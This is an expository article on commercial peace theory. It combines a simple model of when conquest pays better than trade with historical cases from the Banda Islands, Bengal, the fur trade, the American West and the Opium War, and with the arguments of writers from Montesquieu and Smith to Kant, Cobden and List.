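# Commercial peace theory and when trade replaces conquest among powers

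## The claim that trade can replace conquest, and six conditions it needs

Commercial peace theory is the claim that trade and other economic ties between states make war between them less likely. Its stronger form holds that trade can replace conquest, because a state that might once have seized land to grow rich will gain more by buying what it needs and selling what it makes. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that commerce leads to peace, and Kant took up the idea in 1795. Economists and political scientists still disagree about it. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, describe the two main camps. Both start from interdependence, a relation in which each side would lose much if trade with the other stopped. Liberal theorists see trade as something a state would lose by fighting. Realists, who think governments care first about security, see dependence on a foreign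 supplier as a weakness that a government may fight to remove.

Four separate arguments go by the name of commercial peace, and any one of them could hold while the others fail.

The best known argument concerns lost trade. War interrupts trade, so a country that fights gives up consumption it would have had at peace. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost of war. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, measures it as the percentage by which war lowers a country's total consumption. According to Schneider (2010), in *Economics and Conflict*, the economist Solomon Polachek first formalized the argument in 1980.

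A second argument is that an army can capture an industrial city but may be unable to keep it producing at a profit to the captor. If so, this discourages conquest even between countries that don't trade with each other.

Another explanation concerns domestic politics. Exporters, importers and investors lose from war, and as trade grows they gain money and influence they can use to restrain their government. Schneider is wary of this explanation because firms watch their own balance sheets and have little reason to worry about their country's total trade, and because existing theories seldom explain how business pressure reaches policymakers. Exporters also don't always want restraint. Schneider cites Benjamin Fordham's finding that US senators from states with strong export industries were much more likely to support interventionist foreign policies than senators from states whose industries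 compete with imports.

Finally, an old idea holds that commerce changes manners, so that people who deal with foreigners every day lose the desire to fight them. This does not depend on anyone calculating the gains and losses of war, and the test below leaves it out.

### When attack pays

In its simplest form the lost-trade argument is close to a tautology, as Schneider complains. If war always costs more than it brings, no sensible government ever chooses it, and the theory has defined away the wars it set out to explain. A usable version has to allow that attack sometimes pays. It pays when

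pV − C > T

Here p is the chance of winning and C is the cost of the war. V is the value of everything the winner can extract after paying holding costs, the yearly spending on garrisons, administration and repression. T is the value of future trade. People value later income less than present income, so a discount factor reduces each future year's sum. With a factor of 0.95, an income of 100 next year counts as 95 now, and a steady 10 a year for ever, starting now, is worth 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200.

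In an invented example, trade with a neighbour brings in 10 a year, so T is 200. Conquest would yield 30 a year, less holding costs of 10, and 20 a year for ever gives a V of 400. With a 70% chance of winning and a war that costs 100, attack is worth 0.7 × 400 − 100 = 180, which is 20 less than trade.

If the trade has only an 80% chance of surviving each year, T falls to 10 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 42, and attack becomes the much better choice, although neither the armies nor the prize have changed. Even a yearly risk of about 0.6% that trade will end is enough to remove trade's advantage, because it lowers T to 180.

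If instead the trade is secure but the conqueror can extract only 15 a year, it keeps 5 a year after holding costs, V drops to 100, and attack is worth −30. The attacker would then stay at home even if it had no trade to lose, so commerce does not cause this peace. The distinction is easy to miss because two rich trading countries at peace look the same whether or not trade is what prevents war.

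T includes only the trade that two states anticipate. The political scientist Gartzke points out that in an argument of this kind it makes no difference whether they trade already or would begin to trade if peace lasted.

The test also assumes that trade never resumes once fighting starts, which is probably too strong. Thoenig reports estimates by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, from data for 1870 to 1997, that trade between belligerents falls by 85% and returns to normal within about ten years of the end of the fighting. If the attacker's only loss from a failed attack is a fall of that size followed by an even recovery, it loses about 40 of the 200 and keeps the other 160. Because the attack fails in 30% of cases, this adds 48 to the value of attacking and raises it to 228. On that assumption, attacking is worth more than trading, even when nobody doubts that trade would continue.

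Trade losses are large enough to enter a government's calculations about war, but most of the cost of a great war lies elsewhere, so they may not matter much to a government willing to accept mass death and ruined cities. Glick and Taylor put the average cost of the Second World War to the belligerents at 6.6% of their permanent GDP, and the lost trade at 2.5%. Thoenig calculates that the lost trade raised the cost of the war by roughly a third. For pairs of countries within 1,000 km of each other, Thoenig's own model gives an average opportunity cost of 6.1% of consumption for a high-intensity war, based on 2018 trade figures.

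### The six conditions

Each term in the test depends on facts about the two countries. Trade pays better than conquest to the extent that these six hold:

1. **Wealth lies in people's work and organisation more than in land or materials.** An invader can take an oil field whole. Skilled people can leave, and a firm may stop working once its staff scatter.
2. **Force cannot extract most of it.** This keeps V low. Scholars use the word cumulativity for how far a conquered economy adds to the conqueror's strength, as a share of what the same economy would yield if it were the conqueror's own.
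3. **War is costly even to the winner.** The larger C is, the better the chances and the prize have to be.
4. **Both sides expect trade to last.** Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory makes this the deciding factor.
5. **States keep their promises, or someone enforces them.** Otherwise T is worth little, and so is any settlement that might replace a war.
6. **Those who would lose by war influence the decision.** The test weighs a country's gains and losses, while the choice belongs to particular people.

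Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a government that has no hope of extracting wealth from a neighbour may leave it alone even when trade between them is about to end. Very secure and very profitable trade may also protect a neighbour that would be easy to loot.

Trade can affect them, however. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, describe two rivals that dispute some land and sell their goods on the world market. If both export goods that take a lot of land to produce, opening up to trade raises the price of land relative to labour, which gives each rival more reason to arm. The extra arming can cost more than the rivals gain from trade. If both import such goods, land becomes cheaper and each has less reason to arm. So when condition 1 fails, more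 trade can raise the value of what the rivals are disputing.

Condition 6 can also reverse the answer by itself. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli compare the risks and rewards of war for the person who decides with those for the country as a whole. If the two match and states can enforce their treaties, some payment from one country to the other can always avert war. If the decision-maker's bias toward war is strong enough, no payment can. In the example above, a ruler who enjoys the full 280 of expected plunder but bears only half of the war's cost values attack at 230, and so prefers it to trade worth 200.

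The test so far considers only one side, and dependence is often lopsided. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that the less dependent partner can use its position to gain influence over the other. R. Harrison Wagner replied in 1988 that lopsided trade does not turn into political influence so easily. A state with a great deal to lose by fighting is also one that others can pressure, which complicates the case for commercial peace. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that its enemy may become more willing to escalate, which leaves the net effect of trade on war unclear. In Thoenig's simulation, Ukraine, by far the more dependent partner, would have had to concede the equivalent of 1% of its consumption in 2018 to avoid a high-intensity war with Russia. The simulation leaves out everything except economics, but it illustrates how dependence can preserve peace through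 concessions by the weaker side.

### Why costly wars still happen

The inequality holds when a government would rather attack than keep the peace on present terms, but war need not follow, because the terms can change. The central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is why governments fight when they could agree on new terms instead. Suppose two people are bargaining over $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything, so a fight is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. Because war always destroys something, there should nearly always be a bargain that both sides prefer to war.

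In the earlier case, where shaky trade is worth 42 and attack 180, the threatened country could pay tribute. If it pays 7 a year without fail, the tribute is worth 140 to the would-be attacker and raises the value of peace to 182. The victim is also better off than it would be facing a 70% chance of losing 30 a year for ever.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still miss such a bargain. (He sets aside leaders who escape the costs of war, though he thinks they are very important in practice.) One is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength and will than the other does, and each has a reason to exaggerate, since the side that looks stronger gets the better deal. If both sides in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values a fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives $80 to both. Talking does not solve the problem, because a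 weak government would make the same claims as a strong one. Trade may help a little. Schneider describes a proposal by Gartzke and colleagues that movements on financial markets can signal resolve, because a leader who keeps up a threat while investors pull out is visibly accepting economic losses.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal good for both sides fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it. Suppose the tribute, like the trade, has an 80% chance of surviving each year. It would then have to be more than 33 a year to match the value of attacking, but the conqueror could have extracted only 30 by force.

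Fearon compares preemptive war to a standoff between two gunslingers with no sheriff to stop them. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings usually deter cheating in trade, but they don't help here because the first betrayal kills the victim, who then cannot retaliate.

Fearon thinks fear of future weakness causes war more often than fear of surprise attack. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, or 20 in total at the same discount factor. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.4 chance next year, and it would lose 2 by fighting in either year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12. If it waits, the rising state can hand over everything for this year, which is worth 1. From next year on, the rising state will offer only enough to avoid a war, which is 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6, or 5.7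 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 6.7, compared with 12 for fighting now. The rising state would promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. The declining state therefore attacks now to avoid the worse settlement it would have to accept later.

A higher cost of war does little to prevent this. It makes fighting now less attractive to the declining state, but it also weakens that state's bargaining position next year. In this example, the war would have to cost 13, nearly two-thirds of everything in dispute, before waiting became the better choice. If lost trade is only part of the cost of war, it will seldom be large enough to change the decision.

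In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) attributes preventive wars, preemptive attacks and fights over strategic territory all to large, rapid shifts in power. He also doubts that private information explains every war that began in uncertainty. Britain made concessions in the late 1930s, when it knew little of Hitler's aims. As it learned more, it became less willing to concede, and it went to war when it was most certain about whom it faced.

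Powell adds a cause of war that requires no shift in power: a government may prefer one war to paying for deterrence every year, forever. In the first worked example, arms spending of 2 a year that a decisive war would end lowers the value of peace by 40, to 160, which is less than the 180 from attacking. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that when war is not very destructive, this temptation is greatest between states of similar size. Such states tend to gain the most from trading with each other, but they also spend the most on arms, so victory would save them more. If war is destructive enough, peace can hold in their model whatever the states' relative size.

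## Trading companies that conquered their partners, 1600 to 1860

From about 1600, several European governments gave chartered companies a monopoly of trade with a distant region, often with the right to make treaties and wage war. These companies offer a rough test of commercial peace theory, because a single company might trade with one people for generations and conquer another. The Dutch East India Company destroyed the society of the Banda Islands in 1621. Twenty years later it accepted confinement to an islet in Nagasaki harbour to keep trading with Japan. The company sought profit in both places, and the outcomes differed mainly because of what force could achieve and what it would cost.

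### Nutmeg and silver

The Banda Islands, a small group in present-day eastern Indonesia, were the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. *Genocide in the Spice Islands* (2023) puts their population at 15,000 and describes the islanders as free traders. The Dutch company wanted to be their only European or Asian customer. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes a 1616 treaty in which Bandanese representatives agreed to hand over all their nutmeg to the company and not to deal with its competitors. Many islanders kept selling to English and Asian merchants anyway.

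*Spice War* (Mostert, 2023) describes the campaign that followed. Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the company's governor-general, set out at the end of 1620 with 15 large ships carrying 1,655 men, the largest force the company had yet assembled. After some days of hard fighting, his troops held half of Lontor, the main island, and most communities surrendered. Coen then seized 47 leaders and had them tortured into confessing a plot. Three died under interrogation, and the company's Japanese mercenaries executed the other 44. The company deported the people it could catch. Thousands more had fled to the mountains, where they died of hunger and disease while the company's soldiers waited for the rains to end.

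According to older accounts, the campaign killed about 14,000 of the 15,000 islanders, which is probably an overestimate. Van Pagee (2024), in *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda*, once accepted that figure but now points to communities in the Kei Islands whose ancestors left Banda before the attack. Company officials also wrote in 1625 that ships from Makassar, a rival trading power, had picked up 1,500 refugees. The historian Hans Straver estimates that Lontor alone had 4,500 to 5,000 people, of whom about 2,500 died of famine and disease and 1,700 became slaves.

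Banda met almost none of the conditions for trade to pay better than conquest. Its wealth was a tree crop (condition 1), which enslaved workers could harvest under European settlers (condition 2). *The Perkeniersstelsel* (Hsu, 2021), a study of these plantations, finds that they were reliably profitable by 1639. The assault on Lontor killed fewer than ten of the company's men, so condition 3 failed too. Peaceful trade was also worth less to the company than it looks, because on an open market it had to bid against other buyers, and only force could give it the monopoly profit.

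The conquest did cause the company losses elsewhere. Coen's predecessor, Laurens Reael, had warned that too strict a monopoly would antagonise the sultan of Ternate, the company's ally in the clove trade. Artus Gijsels, an official on nearby Ambon, thought the war against the Bandanese necessary, but complained that rice had gone from 20 reals a load to 50 or 60 since the company began driving Asian traders away. After 1621, according to Mostert, frightened clove growers turned to armed traders from Makassar, and by 1625 clove shipments to the Netherlands had dried up. The test in the first section leaves out such losses because it counts only trade with the victim.

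Japan's main exports to the Dutch, silver and later copper, came from mines, so condition 1 failed there much as it did in Banda. But Japan was far stronger militarily than Banda. The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, fielded more than 100,000 men against a single rebellion in 1637 and 1638. Japan suspended Dutch trade in 1628 after a quarrel on Taiwan, and the company eventually handed over its former governor there, Pieter Nuyts, as a prisoner. In 1640 Japanese officials objected to a Christian date on a new Dutch warehouse, and the Dutch pulled the building down. From 1641 they lived on Dejima, an artificial island about 120 metres long, and traded from it under Japanese rules for more than two centuries.

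The Japan trade was very profitable, so fear of losing it must have encouraged the company to obey. But the company had no prospect of conquering Japan, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that trade would have restrained it if conquest had been possible.

### The same company in India, seventy years apart

The English East India Company offers a better comparison because it fought in India twice. By the 1680s it had traded in the Mughal Empire for more than seventy years, mainly exchanging silver for cotton and silk cloth. In 1686 Josiah Child, its dominant director, sent warships and several hundred soldiers to win better terms and a fortified base. The Mughals imprisoned the company's merchants at Surat, and a fleet in Mughal service besieged Bombay for about a year. In 1690 the company's envoys begged for pardon, and the emperor Aurangzeb restored its privileges for a fine of 150,000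 rupees. He also had reason to settle, because English ships could attack Mughal merchants and pilgrims at sea.

The company went back to trading, and trade grew for decades. If fear of losing trade were the main restraint on war, war should have become less likely. Meanwhile, the balance of force shifted. The empire broke up into regional states after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and in wars in southern India in the 1740s, small bodies of drilled infantry beat much larger Indian armies. In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, by then effectively an independent ruler, captured Calcutta after disputes over the company's fortifications and its abuse of customs exemptions. Robert Clive retook the town and conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive's 3,000 men faced about 50,000, most of whom never fought. About 20 of the company's men and 500 of the nawab's were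 killed.

Mir Jafar took the throne and promised 17.7 million rupees in compensation, or roughly £2 million. Clive personally received £234,000. The bigger prize came in 1765, after another victory, when the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and its neighbouring provinces. Clive forecast the yearly account as follows:

| Item | Million rupees |
|---|---|
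| Revenue | 25.0 |
| Army and administration | −6.0 |
| Allowance to the nawab | −4.2 |
| Tribute to the emperor | −2.6 |
| Left for the company | 12.2 |

The surplus came to about £1.65 million. Silver had made up roughly three-quarters of the company's exports to Asia. The company now used taxes from Bengal to buy cloth there, and it almost stopped shipping silver to the region.

Bengal should have been much safer than Banda under condition 1, because its exports depended on the skill of spinners and weavers. Condition 2 failed because a conqueror could profit by taxing the land that fed these workers, without running the looms itself. The company took over a working land tax, with its records and collectors, and used its new power to hold down weavers' pay.

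Clive's forecast proved far too hopeful. Military spending climbed, and famine struck in 1770. The traditional estimate is that 10 million people died, though some historians argue that the number was a small fraction of that. By 1773 the company needed a £1.4 million loan from the British government to stay solvent. Adam Smith would soon attack it as both a bad merchant and a bad ruler. Its employees, meanwhile, had received about £2.2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765, according to a parliamentary committee. The directors in London had not ordered Clive to overthrow the nawab, and the men who made that decision kept much of the plunder while shareholders and Bengalis suffered most of the losses. This is the bias that Jackson and Morelli describe, and it means condition 6 was not met.

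### Furs and farmland

There was much less for a company to seize in the fur trade. In 1670 the English king granted the Hudson's Bay Company some 3.9 million square kilometres of North America without asking the people who lived there. For its first century the company mostly kept a few hundred men or fewer at posts on the coast, and waited for Cree, Assiniboine and other traders to bring beaver pelts. It depended on the trappers' labour and their knowledge of the country. Driving them out would have ended its supply of furs, and it could hardly have supervised forced labour across half a continent. Its posts also relied on Cree hunters for much of their food. Conditions 1 to 3 held reasonably well, and the company directed most of its violence at French and Canadian competitors.

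The fur trade did not guarantee peace, however. From the 1740s, Russian traders in the Aleutian Islands took hostages from coastal villages and forced the men to hunt sea otters. These traders needed the hunters' skill just as much, but the hunters' families could not easily escape. Condition 2 therefore depends on both how skilled people are and whether they can leave or hide.

Newcomers who wanted land had less reason to keep the inhabitants where they were. In Tasmania, British settlers wanted pasture, had almost nothing to buy from the Aboriginal people, and nearly destroyed them within about three decades. French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, by contrast, farmed tidal marsh they had drained. They lived at peace with their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century, until 1755, when Britain began deporting most of the settlers.

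Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) models when settlers and Native Americans fought over land and when they bargained. Each side first decides whether to press its claim. If both do, they can negotiate a transfer or fight. As in Fearon's theory, some deal should suit both sides better than a fight, and the choice depends on how the losses from fighting compare with the effort of negotiating. Superior weapons make raiding easier, while clear land rights make trading easier because the buyer knows whom to pay. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, farming peoples in the East had boundaries that other tribes recognised, but Plains peoples who followed the bison found their claims harder to enforce.

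The main evidence is a count by decade of US treaties and battles with Indian tribes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. After the Civil War, battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. Congress ended treaty-making with the tribes in 1871. Access Genealogy gives 1,065 engagements between regular troops and Indians from 1866 to 1891.

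Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army. Settlers who had to fight for land themselves, or rely on a local militia, had good reason to negotiate. Once the federal government kept a permanent army, taxpayers across the country paid for raids and the settlers kept the land. The army also had its own interest in war. Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an essay very hostile to federal power, quotes Anderson and McChesney on professional soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare". In the earlier test, C may have stayed the same for the country but fallen sharply for the people who pressed for war.

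The cost argument is persuasive, but the count of treaties and battles is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because many treaties were hardly trade. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) found that the US government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land, and *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) stresses that coercion pervaded dealings that avoided open war. The Cherokee are an awkward case for the model. They were farmers with recognised land, yet the United States expelled them in 1838, and several thousand died. It did so under a treaty that a small faction had signed without authority, which such a count would record as trade.

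Payment was unreliable too. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre. The government failed to pay as promised, so the deal had failed on condition 5 well before fighting began in 1862. That year the Santee, short of food after a crop failure, tried to take the land back. After their defeat, the government hanged 38 of them.

The timing also does not neatly fit the standing army explanation. Access Genealogy lists 41,122 soldiers for the Florida war of the 1830s, when treaties still outnumbered battles, and about 16,000 for the campaigns after 1865. By then railways and a far larger settler population had also weakened the position of the Plains peoples, and a count by decade cannot separate these causes.

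### Fighting to open a market

Britain fought its first war with China for trade, so the war does not fit a choice between trade and conquest. British merchants bought Chinese tea and sold opium, which the East India Company produced under monopoly in Bengal. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, and Britain sent a fleet. A motion in the House of Commons to censure the government over its China policy failed by nine votes, and the war went ahead. British records list 69 men killed in battle, and many more died of disease. Estimates of Chinese killed and wounded run as high as 20,000. Under the Treaty of Nanking in 1842, China opened five ports, ceded Hong Kong and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars, 12 million of it for Britain's war costs.

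Governing China would have been very expensive, so conditions 2 and 3 held well enough to discourage full conquest. Those conditions did not prevent a limited war, because Britain wanted a larger T and had little interest in V. Suppose trade is worth 200, as in the earlier example, and a short war costing 20 has a 90% chance of raising it to 300. If defeat would leave trade as it was, the war has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70, and the prospect of more trade is the reason to attack.

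*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) argues that Britain regularly followed a policy of "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Informal control meant commercial treaties, loans and naval pressure on governments that stayed nominally independent. Britain's 1810 treaty with Brazil, for example, set a lower tariff on British goods than on those of Portugal, Brazil's mother country. In the decade from 1841, Britain also took over Sind and the Punjab in India, Natal and the Gold Coast in Africa, and Hong Kong, Labuan and New Zealand farther east. These annexations contradicted the usual view in Gallagher and Robinson's day that mid-Victorian free traders had lost interest in empire.

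The cost of holding territory explains much of the preference. A cooperative local government could secure British trade at its own expense. No more than a sixth of the credit Britain built up abroad between 1815 and 1880 was in the formal empire. In Argentina and Brazil, the classes that prospered from foreign trade came to defend it in local politics, so Britain seldom needed to intervene. Annexation became likely when a local government could not or would not provide security, or when a European rival threatened to move in. Intervention could also undermine the government it relied on. Britain invaded Egypt in 1882 intending to restore a friendly regime and then leave, but the invasion weakened the regime so much that the British stayed.

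Critics object that mid-Victorian ministers never took such a broad view of what government should do for commerce. The thesis is also loose enough to fit almost any outcome, since annexing a territory and leaving it alone can both count as the same policy. It has still lasted. *Informal Empire* quotes the historian John Darwin, who called the thesis's insights the point of departure for most serious work on empire, but also notes that postcolonial scholars dispute what counts as serious work.

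Britain's wars with China opened the Chinese market further to British goods but did not stimulate Chinese exports, so even successful force could yield disappointing trade. The thesis is most useful here for showing what Britain did when a trading partner was too strong to coerce. Russia supplied Britain with valuable grain but refused free trade, and Britain could not compel it. Gallagher and Robinson report that Britain instead tried to develop grain supplies from the Ottoman Empire, where British pressure had already secured a liberal trade policy. British investors hoped to make the American Midwest an economic dependency, as they had made the cotton South, but the United States was strong enough to industrialise behind tariffs.

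## The argument that commerce brings peace, 1748 to 1860

Montesquieu made the best-known early case for commercial peace in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He argued that two nations that trade with each other become mutually dependent, because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. This is the lost-trade argument, though he did not estimate the loss. He also thought that commerce cures prejudice and makes manners gentler, because trade spreads knowledge of how other peoples live and leads everyone to make comparisons. The claim about manners was easier to believe in French because, as Céline Spector points out, *commerce* then meant social contact as well as buying and selling.

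Montesquieu doubted that commerce unites individuals as it unites nations. Where people care only for trade, he wrote, they put a price on everything, even small acts of humanity. Trade gives them a sense of exact justice, which rules out robbery but also the generosity of sometimes overlooking one's own interests. He thought hospitality was more common among bandits than among trading peoples. A trader with such manners deals fairly while the deal is good, so peace depends mostly on nations' need for each other.

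The economist Albert Hirschman traced the history of the idea in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). By the 1600s many writers had given up hope that reason or religion could restrain a ruler's appetite for glory, and looked for a calmer passion to set against it. They settled on money-making, which earlier moralists had condemned as avarice, because it was steady and predictable. One of Montesquieu's examples was the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another place. It let merchants move their wealth out of a king's reach, so confiscation stopped working, which is condition 2 applied to a king's own subjects. The idea is now called *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, and Hirschman found it strange that people used the phrase when the slave trade was at its height.

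### A rich neighbour

Many governments of the period assumed that one country's trade grew at another's expense, which made a rival's commerce worth attacking. Hume argued against this view in *Of the Jealousy of Trade*. He reasoned that a poor neighbour had nothing to exchange for British goods and nothing to teach, and he credited every improvement in British farming and manufacturing over the previous two centuries to the imitation of foreigners. He published the essay while Britain was at war with France, and ended it by praying for the flourishing commerce of Germany, Spain, Italy and "even France itself". He allowed one exception, a country like the Dutch Republic, which lived by carrying and brokering other people's goods and could lose that business as its neighbours developed.

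Hume's essay never mentions war or a rich neighbour's power to wage it. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a neighbour's wealth is an advantage in trade but "dangerous in war and politics", because it pays for fleets and armies. Smith thought commerce ought to be a bond of friendship but had become "the most fertile source of discord and animosity". He blamed merchants and manufacturers who wanted protection from foreign competitors.

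In the second part of *The Rights of Man* (1792), Paine explained the gains from trade with simple arithmetic. An English merchant sends abroad an article that cost one shilling and brings back one that sells for two. The foreign merchant does the same. The two articles were worth two shillings before the exchange and are worth four after it, and neither merchant has taken anything from the other. Governments at war attack the commerce they share, so each loses as if it had attacked its own trade. Paine concluded that commerce would abolish war if governments let it spread as far as it could, and he called the idea of using navies to protect commerce a delusion.

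That conclusion is premature, because a government that sinks a rival's merchant ships loses some customers but may also take over the rival's trade with other countries. Much of the naval fighting between Britain, France and the Dutch was over such trade.

### The price of empire

Smith argued against colonies mostly on grounds of cost, and concluded that Britain got nothing but loss from ruling its own. British law forced the colonies to trade largely with Britain, and he thought this monopoly enriched some merchants while the whole nation paid to defend it. He put the cost of the Seven Years' War at more than £90 million. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Liberty in the Shadow of Bonaparte*, he saw both that war and the later one in America as wars for the monopoly of colonial trade.

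Adam Smith did not expect Britain to give up its colonies, because national pride stood in the way and the colonies supplied jobs and fortunes to the people who would have to make the decision. He was harsher about the East India Company. Its officials in Bengal wanted to get rich and go home, and once they had left, he wrote, an earthquake could swallow the country without affecting their interests.

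Paine agreed that ruling foreign territory costs more than the trade with it earns. He expected other nations to copy revolutionary France, which he thought had lost interest in foreign possessions. France declared war on Austria about two months after his book came out, and it invaded Egypt in 1798.

Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born French liberal, gave the fullest version of the argument in *De l'esprit de conquête et de l'usurpation* in 1814, as Napoleon's empire was collapsing. He treated war and commerce as two means to the same end, possessing what one wants. Commerce, he argued, is an attempt to get by agreement what one no longer hopes to take by force, and a man who was always the strongest would never think of it. People turn to exchange as a gentler and surer method after they try war, meet resistance and sometimes fail. A successful war in ancient times brought slaves, tribute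 and land, but Constant claimed that a modern war costs more than it brings in, even when it succeeds. He repeated the argument in an 1819 speech, which appears in English as *The Character of Modern Exchanges*, and announced that the time had come for trade to replace war.

In the terms of the earlier test, Constant was saying that pV − C had fallen below T. He gave no figures, and Napoleon's armies had lived largely off conquered countries for years. Because his reasoning also depends on resistance, it gives a state good reason to trade with an equal, but no reason to stop at trade with a people who can't fight back. The Dutch company behaved roughly this way, trading with Japan but conquering Banda. France began its conquest of Algeria in 1830, the year Constant died.

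Adam Smith attributed the crimes of Europeans in the Americas and the East Indies to their superior force. He hoped that trade would spread knowledge until every people was strong enough to make the others afraid. On this view, trade brings peace by making conquest harder, but it may do little for weak peoples until they gain that strength.

### Who pays for war and who chooses it

Kant relied on trade less than his reputation suggests. In the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that the spirit of commerce is incompatible with war and sooner or later takes hold in every state. He thought money was perhaps the most dependable power a state has, so governments promote peace, and mediate in other people's quarrels, without any moral motive. He added that this was not certain enough to predict the future. Much of his plan rests instead on a federation of free states and on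 republican government, in which the citizens who would fight and pay for a war must first consent to it. He wrote that a monarch who gives up nothing by war can decide on it as lightly as on a party.

Kant also saw that trade could pay for war. He wanted to forbid states to borrow for war because credit gave a borrowing state a larger war chest than any other state's treasure, and thriving trade kept the credit going. He attributed the practice to the English, a commercial people. Smith similarly complained that borrowing hid the cost of war from people in the capital, who enjoyed reading about distant victories in the newspapers. He thought governments would start fewer wars and end them sooner if they had to pay for them out of each year's taxes. Both men were describing a failure of condition 6.

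In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant condemned the conduct of Europe's trading states overseas. He wrote that they treated visiting a people as the same as conquering it, and that they had spread war and famine in India. He thought China and Japan were wise to restrict them. Worst of all, he added, these outrages were not even profitable. He wrote that the trading ventures were close to collapse and that the sugar islands mainly trained sailors for the navies that fought Europe's wars. The Dutch state took over its failing East India Company in 1796.

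Richard Cobden, a Manchester cotton manufacturer, turned the argument into a political campaign. His Anti-Corn Law League pressed Parliament to abolish the tariffs on imported grain, which it voted to do in 1846. In a speech that January, Cobden compared free trade to gravity, saying it would draw people together across race, creed and language. He predicted that the motive for large empires and great navies would die away. If a country can buy and sell anywhere, it gains little by ruling a market. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat held that free trade implied the abolition of war.

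Cobden also believed that aristocrats ran British foreign policy for their own benefit, and that a commercial public would be more peaceful. The election of 1857 tested this idea. After Cobden carried a motion in the House of Commons against the government's conduct in a new conflict with China, Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, called an election and won it. Cobden lost, and so did his ally John Bright in Manchester, the home of the free trade movement, where Bright's opposition to the Crimean War had already cost him support. In 1860 Cobden negotiated a treaty that cut tariffs between Britain and France, but Parliament approved money that same year for forts against a French invasion.

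### Objections from the time

Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Adam Ferguson thought gentler manners might be dangerous. Rousseau argued in 1750 that luxury destroys courage, and complained that modern politicians talked only of commerce and money. Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher who had been chaplain to a Highland regiment, warned in 1767 that a people who leave fighting to paid specialists may lose their liberty. An attacker has a higher p against a rich country that cannot defend itself. Smith answered that firearms are expensive and so favour rich nations. Constant likewise observed that warlike peoples had once always subdued commercial ones, but that commercial peoples now resisted them successfully.

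Rousseau also doubted that close ties make peoples more peaceful. In 1761 he wrote that Europe's peoples were so entangled that their quarrels were almost as cruel as civil wars. The translator's introduction to *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe* (1917) presents a federation as the only practicable way of ending these quarrels.

Alexander Hamilton objected on historical grounds in *Federalist* No. 6 (1787), where he was trying to persuade Americans that their states would fight one another if they stayed separate, even as commercial republics. He asked whether commercial motives had not caused as many wars as the desire for territory once had. Carthage, Venice and Holland had all lived by trade and fought often. He argued that the British public had sometimes dragged the monarch into war.

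The career of Robert Walpole, Britain's leading minister from 1721 to 1742, offers evidence both for and against the argument that commerce brings peace. Ahsan, Panza and Song (2019), in *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, cite his refusal to send troops to the War of the Polish Succession in the 1730s as a case of trade restraining a government. But in 1739 merchants and their friends in Parliament pushed him into a war with Spain that grew out of British smuggling in Spanish America. The merchants had little to gain in Poland, while Spain was keeping them out of a rich market.

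Friedrich List, a German economist, accepted that free trade among equals would favour peace, but argued in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841) that countries were not yet equal. Britain had built up its industry behind tariffs and now recommended free trade to countries that still needed them. If they agreed, List thought, they would end up subject to the strongest manufacturing and naval power. Britain's plans for the American Midwest fit his suspicion fairly well. He also accused free traders of reversing cause and effect, because in every case he knew of, political union had come before commercial union. But protecting industry, as he proposed, also weakens an incentive for peace, since a country that makes everything at home has less trade to lose by fighting.

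### Storms, wheat prices and war

None of these writers could measure whether trade was making Europe more peaceful. Ahsan and colleagues tried to measure this for 1640 to 1850 by testing, year by year, whether pairs among 12 European states were less likely to start fighting if they traded more with the Americas. Comparable trade records begin only in the 1800s, so they inferred trade from wheat prices. If a 10% price rise in Pennsylvania goes with a 4% rise in London, the pass-through is 0.4, and a higher number suggests closer trade. In the years with trade records, countries with higher pass-through did trade more.

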